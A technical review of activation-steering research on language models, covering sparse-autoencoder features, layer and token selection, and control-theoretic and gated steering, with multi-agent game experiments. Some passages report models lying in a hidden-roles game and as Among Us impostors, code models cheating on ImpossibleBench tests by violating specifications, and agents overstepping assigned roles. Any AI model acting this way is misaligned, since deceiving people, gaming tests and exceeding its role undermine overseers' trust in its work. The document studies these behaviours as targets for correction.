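The first row comes from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *COLD-Steer* (2026) criticises methods such as BiPO for requiring many labelled examples, several passes through the data and extensive tuning. The objection about labelled examples looks too strong given the results with 72 pairs, and sometimes with one, although a vector trained on little data is more likely to depend on accidental features of the examples.

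The evidence better supports the objection about tuning. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 training runs to find good settings for each combination of loss and intervention on the Gemma-2 models, and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a search for a BiPO vector that increases or decreases relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user in Llama-3.1. The researchers trained 32 vectors across 16 candidate layers in two sizes of the model and evaluated them after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data.

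Mean-difference vectors need tuning as well. Robertson and colleagues allow 50 trials per behaviour to find the best layer and strength, and in each trial the steered model generates text and another model judges it. To shorten the search, they first measure how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction at each layer. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average. They think many reports that a behaviour can't be steered result from too little searching. A study that tunes an optimised vector over 72 runs but uses a single default layer for the mean difference would therefore exaggerate the benefit of training.

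Computation is a smaller obstacle. The weights stay frozen, so the backward pass can skip their gradients, although the computer still has to store intermediate results from the later layers. Sun and colleagues estimate that training one vector for Gemma-2-2B takes about 666 trillion operations, which a modern GPU could in principle perform in seconds.

HyperSteer spreads its training compute over many behaviours. Sun and colleagues fit a curve to the compute per behaviour, which falls from about 1,560 trillion operations with 10 behaviours to about 88 trillion with several thousand. By this curve, HyperSteer takes less compute than training separate vectors only above about 280 behaviours. For a single cooperation vector, direct training takes less compute unless someone has already trained HyperSteer for the same model.

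## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a model's activations on ordinary text. Unlike mean-difference vectors, probes and optimised vectors, it doesn't require anyone to choose a behaviour first and supply examples, target responses or rewards for it. Researchers instead search the learned directions for ones that seem to concern trust, cooperation or deception. Plausible candidates are easy to find, but their labels predict their effects poorly, and steering with them can make the model's text much worse.

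### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the language model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values a, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training determines W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec. The function f sets negative values to zero, and often small positive ones too. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, dᵢ, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of these directions plus the constant b_dec. A feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero.

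In the version that Chojnacki (2025) describes in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The penalty pushes a small value down as hard as a large one, so many values end up at exactly zero. Suppose a toy autoencoder has four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0, 1), and no constant term. It could rebuild the activation (2, 0.6, 0.8) from three features, with values (2, 0.6, 0, 0.8), or from two, with values (2, 0, 1, 0). Both are exact, but the values add up to 3.4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when fewer features are used. Real autoencoders are much larger. The one Chojnacki uses for Gemma-2B describes activations of 2,048 numbers with 16,384 features.

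### Raising and lowering a feature

The appendix of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering by clamping. The researcher encodes the activation, replaces the chosen feature's value aᵢ with a fixed number c, decodes the edited list and passes the result to the rest of the model. The edit changes the rebuilt activation by

(c − aᵢ)dᵢ

In the toy example, raising the third feature from 1 to 3 adds (0, 1.2, 1.6). Clamping this way also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the activation changes even when c equals aᵢ. Chojnacki avoids this loss by adding a multiple of dᵢ to the original activation, which makes dᵢ an ordinary steering vector.

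Features overlap, so a push along one also moves the activation along others. In the toy example, the second and third directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a push of length 1 along the third moves the activation by 0.6 along the second. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that this overlap partly predicts how strong a push needs to be. For each of a set of features that fire more on unsafe requests than on neutral text, they looked for the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, features with many close neighbours tended to need a weaker push (a rank correlation of −0.55). The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.27 or closer to zero.

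All 300 features tested in Llama eventually reached the 10-point threshold. This could mean that the features were well chosen, or that a hard enough push in almost any direction makes Llama refuse. Steering with random directions would distinguish these explanations, but neither of the two reported controls does this.

### Searching for cooperation

Researchers can find a feature by searching the feature labels, which language models usually write after reading the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. They can also run the model on a game prompt and test every feature that fires. Neither method requires examples of cooperation and defection, so researchers can discover a relevant direction they hadn't thought of.

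Many researchers still choose among candidate features by contrasting examples. Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples that do and don't fit it, finds features that distinguish the two sets, and then optimises the values it sets them to. The user supplies no examples, but the choice of features depends on the contrast between the generated ones, so there is the same risk of picking up tone or vocabulary.

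A feature that fires on a concept may have little influence on whether the model expresses it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore score each feature's input and output roles separately. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much steering strongly with the feature promotes a token from the list when the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

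Few features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores were common in later ones. One feature at layer 8 fired on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it produced nothing about the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Steering with a hair feature at layer 22, which had an output score of 0.81, led the model to describe a girl whose hair was a mess.

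Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of promoted tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this gain follows from the method, because Arad and colleagues selected features that promote certain tokens and then counted those tokens. On the AxBench task, the filter multiplied their unfiltered scores by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another. For cooperation, the filter could favour features that promote the word "Cooperate", which is easier than producing a cooperative strategy.

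Ranking features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the top-ranked features is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

Even a feature with a strong effect can do the opposite of what its label suggests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activates on statements such as a model's reminder that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to 0% (the activation vectors' average length was about 1,577). At 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of those answers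 were fully coherent.

### Two Llama agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

*Feature-Based Analysis of Safety-Relevant Multi-Agent Behavior* (Kapros, Kapros and Moodley, 2025) describes a hackathon experiment in which two agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the Prisoner's Dilemma for up to 50 rounds. Each prisoner served one year if both stayed silent and five if both confessed. If only one confessed, that prisoner went free and the other served ten years.

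They compared three ways of changing an agent's play:

- **Prompting:** an instruction such as "Be more cooperative".
- **Automatic feature steering:** Auto Steer, which chose and strengthened features for cooperation or defection.
- **Manual feature steering:** a fixed set of features whose strength the experimenters multiplied themselves.

To choose the manual set, they had a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 with 500 million parameters, play the game. They sorted its responses into cooperation and defection, then kept the features that were among the most active on one group but not on the other.

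Kapros and colleagues generally saw stronger effects from feature steering than from prompting, but they called the experiments "very toy" and the analysis qualitative, and drew no firm conclusion. Their post gives no cooperation rates for the three methods, so the size of the difference is unknown. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because they prompted each agent to either always cooperate or always defect. If an agent follows that instruction, steering it toward the same behaviour adds nothing, and steering it toward the opposite behaviour has to override the prompt.

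The experimenters used the same autoencoder to look for signs of deception. In the defecting agent, a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" had a score of 838. A later analysis with more strategies found features related to deception under almost every strategy, and Kapros and colleagues concluded that agents in this game systematically develop such representations. A simpler explanation is the story in the prompt, which describes two people under arrest for a serious crime and raises the question of whether the other will confess. The experimenters measured the features across the text of the whole game history, so deception features could activate on that story whatever the agent intended. Running the same payoffs as an investment game would show how much of the signal comes from the story.

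Kapros and colleagues listed a systematic comparison of steering techniques, including linear probes, as future work.

### Good faith, sacrifice and the colour green

Chojnacki's study has much more data on features and cooperation, but it did not include a second agent. Gemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B each chose between two investments, "project green" and "project blue". Each partner earned $5 if both chose green and $3 if both chose blue. If they chose differently, the one who chose blue earned $7 and the other earned nothing, so green was cooperation and blue was defection.

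Three rounds of this game have 64 possible histories. Chojnacki put each history in the prompt and recorded the probability that the model would choose blue in the fourth round. For Gemma-2B, 2,339 features were active on at least one token of the prompt, and Chojnacki tested all of them in both directions, which took almost 300,000 runs. Without steering, the average probability of defection was about 55% in the two Gemma models and 70% in Llama.

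| Feature | Model | Average defection, lower and higher | Change that gives less defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23%, 95% | Adding |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 4%, 80% | Subtracting |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22%, 69% | Adding |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47%, 50% | Reported both ways |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34%, 84% | Adding |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42%, 95% | Adding |
| Good or bad faith | Llama-3-8B | 47%, 75% | Reported both ways |

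Chojnacki's main result comes from steering with the last feature, which fires on mentions of good and bad faith in business and religion. The abstract reports that this lowers defection by 28 percentage points, but that figure is the gap between steering in opposite directions. Compared with the unsteered model, the reduction is about 23 points.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. The main text gives 47% for adding the feature and 75% for subtracting it, while the appendix gives the reverse. Readers can't tell from the feature's label which version is correct, because the feature fires on bad faith as well as good. Anyone using the feature would have to test both adding and subtracting it.

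The trust feature had almost no effect and did not fire on the prompt, although trust seems central to the game. The environment feature moved Llama's choice by 53 points, almost twice as far as the feature for good or bad faith. The cooperative option was called "project green", and "green" often refers to the environment, so the feature may simply have made that word more likely. Chojnacki instead treats the environment feature as an unexpected concept that several models share. Swapping the project colours would test whether the wording explains the effect of each feature in the table, including good or bad faith.

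Chojnacki also selected the notable features for their extreme effects in a very large search, and reported those effects on the same 64 histories used in the search. Some large effects would probably appear by chance, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved Llama-3-8B's choice a long way with only three random directions. Testing the selected features on new wordings of the game would give a fairer estimate of their effects.

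Steering with unrelated features sometimes disrupted the task. Even weak steering could make both valid answers, "green" and "blue", improbable, so that the model answered with a word unrelated to the game. Chojnacki therefore chose strengths for each model that kept the combined probability of the two words close to 100%. A high combined probability confirms that the model still gives a valid answer, but not that it still understands the payoffs or could explain its choice.

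The experiment is also limited because it recorded only one move. In a preliminary study, Chojnacki had unsteered Mixtral 8x7B play full games of up to 50 rounds. Against a partner who always cooperated, it defected in roughly 20% of rounds in some games and 80% in others, with the same prompt and a low sampling temperature of 0.1. Early moves seem to determine how the rest of a game goes, so a 23-point change in one move could have a much larger or smaller effect by the end.

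### Lying in a game of hidden roles

If turning down deception features made an agent honest, those features would be particularly useful in groups of agents. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. A scripted transcript puts the model in the sixth round as the hidden leader of one team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game.

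In the version used for the steering tests, the teams were Snails and Slugs. The model led the Slugs but claimed to be a Snail. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, and none of these adjustments stopped the lie. Setting one feature, labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", to its lowest or highest value did not stop the lie either. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

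A separate test on a Gemma model suggests that the labels are part of the problem. Features with names such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. These features may respond to text about deception, and a lie need not mention deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that lying may depend on many features at once. They call the results preliminary. A test of whether lying stops could also miss a feature that makes lying somewhat less frequent.

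### Loss of coherence

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how Auto Steer affects the rest of a model's output. They gave 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and tried to make the models answer in 14 styles, such as humorous, diplomatic or misleading. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer on its fit to the style and its coherence, each out of 5.

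| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

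Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, but it made both models much less accurate, by an amount that varied with the style. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model to be educational, it answered only 25% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect lost formatting, because they counted answers without the required tag as wrong.

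They used only Auto Steer's default strength, so weaker steering might have preserved more of the accuracy. None of the 14 styles was cooperation, so the results may not apply to a game. The results are still relevant to the hackathon experiment, in which Kapros and colleagues used Auto Steer on the same 70B model and reported no measure of coherence. Some of the stronger effect they saw could have come from agents that no longer reasoned clearly about the game.

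Changing several features together, as Auto Steer does, can cause damage that tests of single features miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B that all seemed to concern philosophical or introspective language. A recipe for tomato soup stayed intact when they suppressed any one feature, but suppressing all three replaced the ingredients with placeholder text. The combined push was no larger than a single-feature push they had also tested. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed equally hard in random directions.

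The usual automatic checks can miss this kind of failure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for repeated loops and abnormal length flagged nothing in some settings where the model's vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. They recommend measuring vocabulary variety as well. In a game where the agent only names a move, that measure wouldn't reveal a breakdown either, so an experimenter would also need to have the steered agent explain its choice or calculate the payoffs.

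## Choosing the strength, place and timing of the intervention

The same steering direction can give different results depending on the strength, layers and tokens the experimenter chooses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Llama-3-8B stayed fluent when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped one token, but wrote gibberish when they added the same vector strongly to every token at three layers.

### Ways to apply a direction

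Let v be a direction of length one, and let ρ = v·h be the activation's component along it. Constant addition, h′ = h + αv, raises ρ by α at every token. Clamping, h′ = h + (c − ρ)v, sets ρ to c at every token. Gated steering acts only when a detector calls for it. If the detector is ρ itself, with a threshold m, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) test two gated methods in which the size of the push also depends on ρ. The first adds (s − ρ)v to every token below the threshold, which moves it to a target s. The second adds 2α(m − ρ)v, which for α = 1 moves a token as far above the threshold m as it was below it.

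Suppose three tokens have components of −3, −0.5 and 1.5 along v, and the threshold is 0. The table gives their components after steering.

| Method | Token at −3 | Token at −0.5 | Token at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition, α = 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Clamping, c = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gated addition, α = 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gated push to a target, s = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gated reflection, α = 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

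Constant addition leaves the worst token below the threshold and pushes the best one further than necessary. Clamping removes the differences between the tokens. The gated methods leave the best token unchanged, and reflection also makes only a small change to a token just below the threshold.

Rotation changes the direction of an activation and keeps its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates within a plane that contains the behaviour's direction, and *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same method. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the plane, the part of h inside it is h_P = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂. Rotating this part to an angle θ from b₁ gives

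h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For example, let h = (3, 4, 1) and let the plane be spanned by the first two axes, b₁ and b₂. The part of h inside the plane has length 5, so an angle of 0° gives (5, 0, 1) and an angle of 90° gives (0, 5, 1). Rotation can't raise the component along b₁ above 5, whereas addition can raise it without limit. But rotation overwrites the original component along b₂.

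### The smallest push that reaches a target

An operator who wants a probe's score w·h to reach a target t can calculate the shortest push that gets it there. If δ is the push, then w·(h + δ) = t, so w·δ = t − w·h. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, which means that

‖δ‖ ≥ |t − w·h| / ‖w‖

The two sides are equal only when δ lies along w. Writing δ = kw gives k‖w‖² = t − w·h, and therefore

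δ = ((t − w·h)/‖w‖²) w

Suppose w = (3, 4), the current score is 2 and the target is 12. The squared length of w is 25, so k is (12 − 2)/25 = 0.4 and the push is (1.2, 1.6). This push has a length of 2 and raises the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Changing only the first number would require a push of length 3.33.

If w has length one, the formula is the same as the one for clamping, so clamping is the smallest change that brings a component to a given value. To aim for a probability p instead of a score, the operator sets t to log(p/(1 − p)) − b, where b is the probe's constant.

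A longer push can disturb other text less than the shortest one. In the earlier example of a penalty on side effects, the matrix F has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the disturbance is ½δᵀFδ. The shortest push that reaches the target, (1.2, 1.6), has a disturbance of 4.16. The push that reaches it with the smallest disturbance, (0.41, 2.19), is slightly longer but lowers the disturbance to 2.74.

### Controllers that act at every layer

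*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) applies the idea of a smallest push throughout a model. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a probe at each layer to predict a property of the text, such as toxicity, and choose a range of allowed scores. As the model writes, their method scores each new token's activation at the chosen layers. If a score is outside the range, the method adds the smallest push that brings it back. For example, with probe weights w = (3, 4) and an allowed range from 5 to 15, a score of 8 needs no push, and a score of 2 needs a push of (0.36, 0.48) to reach 5.

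If the probe defines the region, this guarantees where the activation ends up, but not what the model writes. Cheng and Amo Alonso give conditions under which the guarantee would extend to the text, but acknowledge that these conditions involve rigid assumptions.

Choosing the strength of each push is also harder because later layers transform every push made before them. Suppose an operator wants to raise a final score by 10 using two interventions, and a layer between them doubles whatever the first one adds. The two pushes, u₁ and u₂, must then satisfy 2u₁ + u₂ = 10. The first push alone would have to be 5, and the second alone 10. The combination with the smallest sum of squares is u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 2.

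Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make this calculation for a whole model. Their method, Activation-LQR, approximates each layer k by a matrix A_k that describes how a small change passes through it. It then uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering, to balance the squared distance from a target against the squared size of the pushes. The result is a matrix K_k for each layer, and the push on the last token is

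u_k = (β_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

Here v_k is the unit-length mean-difference direction at layer k, and β_k is the target component along it. If K_k left v_k unchanged, the intervention would be clamping. Each target is proportional to the length of its layer's mean-difference vector, because activations differ in size between layers. The method computes the matrices K_k once, but measures the shortfall β_k − v_k·h_k for every token.

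Reusing the matrices works only if a layer responds similarly in different contexts. Skifstad and colleagues measured how similar each layer's main directions of response were across contexts in Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts about a single concept.

They also built a simpler controller, S-PID, which has the same targets but reacts to the error at each layer without predicting what later layers will do. The table compares the two controllers. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic continuations, and the truthfulness score combines the percentages of true and informative answers. MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, measures some of the side effects.

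| Test and model | Result: unsteered | S-PID | Activation-LQR | MMLU: unsteered | S-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B | 46 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen-2.5-14B | 53 | 61 | 76 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen-2.5-32B | 55 | 79 | 85 | 83 | 79 | 75 |

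Prediction across layers helped most with toxicity, where it did not reduce MMLU accuracy in these two models. For truthfulness in the Qwen models, the extra gain came with a further loss of about four points on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method for its main result and the variety of its text, without holding other side effects equal, so some of Activation-LQR's advantage may come from stronger steering. They tested each model alone, and neither toxicity nor truthfulness involves choosing between one's own payoff and a partner's.

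### Choosing the layer

Many experimenters steer at the middle layer by default. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, shows that this can fail completely and proposes a measure that predicts where a vector will work. It uses the logit lens to read word predictions from intermediate layers. Given a set of prompts that each have a one-token answer, the measure for a layer is

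A_lin = the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first

For the prompt "2 + 5 =", a layer succeeds if its top prediction is "7". The measure needs no training and only one run of the model per prompt.

Billa tested whether A_lin predicts steering effects by building a mean-difference vector for one answer at every layer, adding it to prompts with other answers, and recording how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. Across 24 concepts and five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from concepts with an A_lin near zero, which could hardly be steered. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

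The measure also identified good layers to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five question types. For the fifth, geography, the highest A_lin was at layer 25, where the effect was 0.1% of that at layer 22. In another test on the same model, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

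Billa's explanation is that adding a vector changes the final word scores roughly as though the model had applied its output matrix to the vector directly. Steering then works where the output matrix turns the vector into a higher score for the target word. A probe can't reveal this. Billa's trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. Billa distinguishes three situations:

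- If even a non-linear classifier can't recover the answer from a layer, no steering method should work there.
- If a non-linear classifier can recover it but the logit lens can't, a mean-difference vector should fail, although an autoencoder feature might succeed.
- If the logit lens can recover it, a mean-difference vector should work.

The suggestion about autoencoder features is a prediction that Billa did not test.

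In the four transformer models where Billa traced the measure layer by layer, it stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers, which suggests steering late. Experiments on broader behaviour suggest steering earlier. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, most effectively at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vector worked at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly at all at layer 28. A likely reason is that late steering can promote one word directly, whereas a change in how the model composes a whole answer needs several later layers to act on it.

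Choosing the layer by A_lin could therefore favour a vector that only makes the word "Cooperate" more likely. An experimenter who wants to change how the agent reasons should choose the layer by the agent's moves in full games, preferably with neutral action names.

*TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers for steering by the geometry of the differences between paired examples, without trial steering. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to pick a layer for each prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one layer for detection and five neighbouring layers for steering, because the effect on behaviour was spread across those five.

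### Choosing the tokens

The usable strength depends heavily on which tokens are steered. For mean-difference vectors in a Gemma and a Llama model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum strength at 3 when steering every token and 5 when steering every prompt token. When it steered only the last prompt token, or only the generated tokens, the maximum was 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama. An experimenter would therefore learn little about which of two choices of tokens is better by comparing them at the same strength.

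*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that moving the steering strength α even slightly away from zero increases the error of next-token predictions on the training text. In practice, we therefore need to know which tokens give the most control for a given increase in error.

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, compares steering a code-writing model only while it reads the prompt with steering it throughout the whole sequence. Both methods subtract a mean-difference vector for cheating from the activations at several layers. The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, where code can pass the tests only by violating the written specification.

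| Tasks | Steering | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 103 | None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| All 103 | Prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| All 103 | Whole sequence | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Subset with the most cheating | Prompt only | 0% | 31.3% |
| Subset with the most cheating | Whole sequence | 6.3% | 50.0% |

On the subset, steering only during the prompt ended cheating but left fewer legitimate solutions. The thesis takes this as a sign that the model commits to cheating mainly while processing the prompt. On the full set, however, steering the whole sequence left less cheating and slightly more legitimate solutions than steering only during the prompt.

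The subset may also be very small. Its percentages are all consistent with 16 tasks, which would make the difference in cheating one task and the difference in legitimate solutions three. On the full set, prompt-only steering cut both cheating and legitimate solutions by about half, so it may have just made the model worse at writing working code. Steering the whole sequence cut cheating by almost 90% and legitimate solutions by about 40%, which is better evidence that steering affects cheating specifically.

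An even shorter intervention can be enough for some behaviour. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steer from the last token of the prompt and stop after one or five tokens. The effect can continue after steering stops because the model's attention mechanism lets later tokens draw on the stored activations of earlier ones, and because the first steered words become part of the text that the model continues. In one example, steering the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

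A stronger push on one token can partly replace weaker pushes on many. If a later token gives attention weight aᵢ to each steered position i, then adding λr at all of them has roughly the same effect on one attention head as adding βr at a single position j, where

β = λ(Σaᵢ)/aⱼ

With five steered positions of equal weight, β is 5λ. The match is exact only if the push leaves the attention weights unchanged. Matching the attention output doesn't determine which strength gives the best behaviour, so Zhu and Zhu still chose strengths by testing them.

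They compared these short interventions with steering every generated token in four Qwen and OLMo models. The five tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two formatting rules for answers to mathematics problems. The short interventions often kept much of the control and preserved more accuracy, but steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the formatting rules, while steering did better on safety and the other rule.

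The formatting result is relevant to games because the model had to reason before giving its answer in the required form, just as an agent may reason before naming its move. But an agent's harness starts a new turn every round, so an operator might have to repeat the intervention each time. Zhu and Zhu leave tasks that need control at several stages to future work.

### Steering over several turns

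Herbster and colleagues tested whether selective steering still works in longer conversations. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. In a typical honesty scenario, the user asked about a code review in which the model had missed a security flaw.

They trained a probe on 50 pairs of good and bad responses and used its weight vector for all three methods: constant addition, the gated push to a target and the gated reflection. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most honest or compassionate responses while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. A second, unsteered copy of the model then played the user in 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion.

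All three methods restored honesty and compassion throughout, but constant addition produced the most repetition, both of whole sentences and of four-word phrases from earlier turns, and its text became less coherent over the ten-turn conversations. Reflection produced the least repetition, close to the normal level in the honesty conversations, and pushing to a target fell in between. Constant addition may cause more repetition because it keeps pushing tokens that already express the wanted behaviour.

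A gate protects ordinary text only if its threshold is set correctly. In Llama, neutral text often scored near or below the honesty threshold, so the gate opened on text that needed no correction. Pushing these tokens to a target moved them a long way and reduced the model's general ability. Reflection reduced it less, as its formula would suggest, because it barely moves tokens just below the threshold.

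Herbster and colleagues also applied honesty steering to *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. Steering only the two impostors with the push to a target raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%, while steering them with reflection raised it to 80%. The main results for this game omit constant addition, so they show that honesty steering can work among several agents but not whether selectivity caused the improvement.

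A model may become harmful later in a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) replays such conversations with a cap on how far activations can drift along a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. The cap reduced harmful responses in its case studies. Because the replays kept the original user messages, they don't show how users would have reacted to the changed answers.

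### Keeping agents to their roles

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, use gated steering on teams of agents that write software together. Each agent has a role, such as chief executive, programmer or code reviewer, but sometimes does another agent's work. In one case, a code reviewer instructed only to comment also rewrote the program. Because the agents share a goal, this is a failure of coordination rather than a conflict of interest as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

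Their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS), has two parts for each role. The first is a mean-difference vector v: the average activation at the end of a subtask's prompt with the role's instructions, minus the average without them. Adding it should strengthen the effect of the instructions. The second part is a linear probe trained on the activations at the end of responses that stayed within the role and responses that overstepped it. At each new token, the probe estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping, and the method sets the strength accordingly:

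h′ = h + αpv

If α is 1.2, the method adds 0.12v to an activation with p = 0.1 and 1.08v to one with p = 0.9. For the code reviewer, p began to rise before the agent started writing code, so the method could act before the overstepping appeared in the text.

Yang and colleagues tested two systems for organising such teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT, running on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prepared the vectors and probes on 2,000 tasks from one dataset and tested them on 1,200 software requests from another. They steered only the roles that often overstepped: the chief executive, chief product officer and code reviewer in ChatDev, and the product and project managers in MetaGPT. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response overstepped, and its labels matched human labels on 96% to 100% of a sample, depending on the role.

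The study compared DRAS with the original system and three other remedies. One added an example of good and bad conduct to the prompt. Another had GPT-4o check each response and made the agent try again if it had overstepped. The third fine-tuned the model for each role. The study also tested two simpler versions of DRAS, one with a fixed strength and one that switched full steering on when p passed 0.5. The table gives the results for ChatDev with Qwen.

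| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Overstepping responses | Quality | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 42.7% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 s | 37,700 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 s | 31,900 |
| Check and retry | 15.3% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 s | 26,100 |
| Steering, fixed strength | 5.9% | 93 | 0.821 | 207 s | 22,800 |
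| Steering, on or off | 9.8% | 151 | 0.822 | 237 s | 27,600 |
| DRAS | 7.8% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 s | 24,300 |

In MetaGPT with Llama, DRAS reduced the share of tasks with overstepping from 25.3% to 7.8%. Compared with the original system, it raised quality by 10% to 11%, sped up task completion by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 and cut token use by 27% to 39% across all four combinations of system and model. Agents that keep to their roles do less duplicate work, which probably explains much of the saving.

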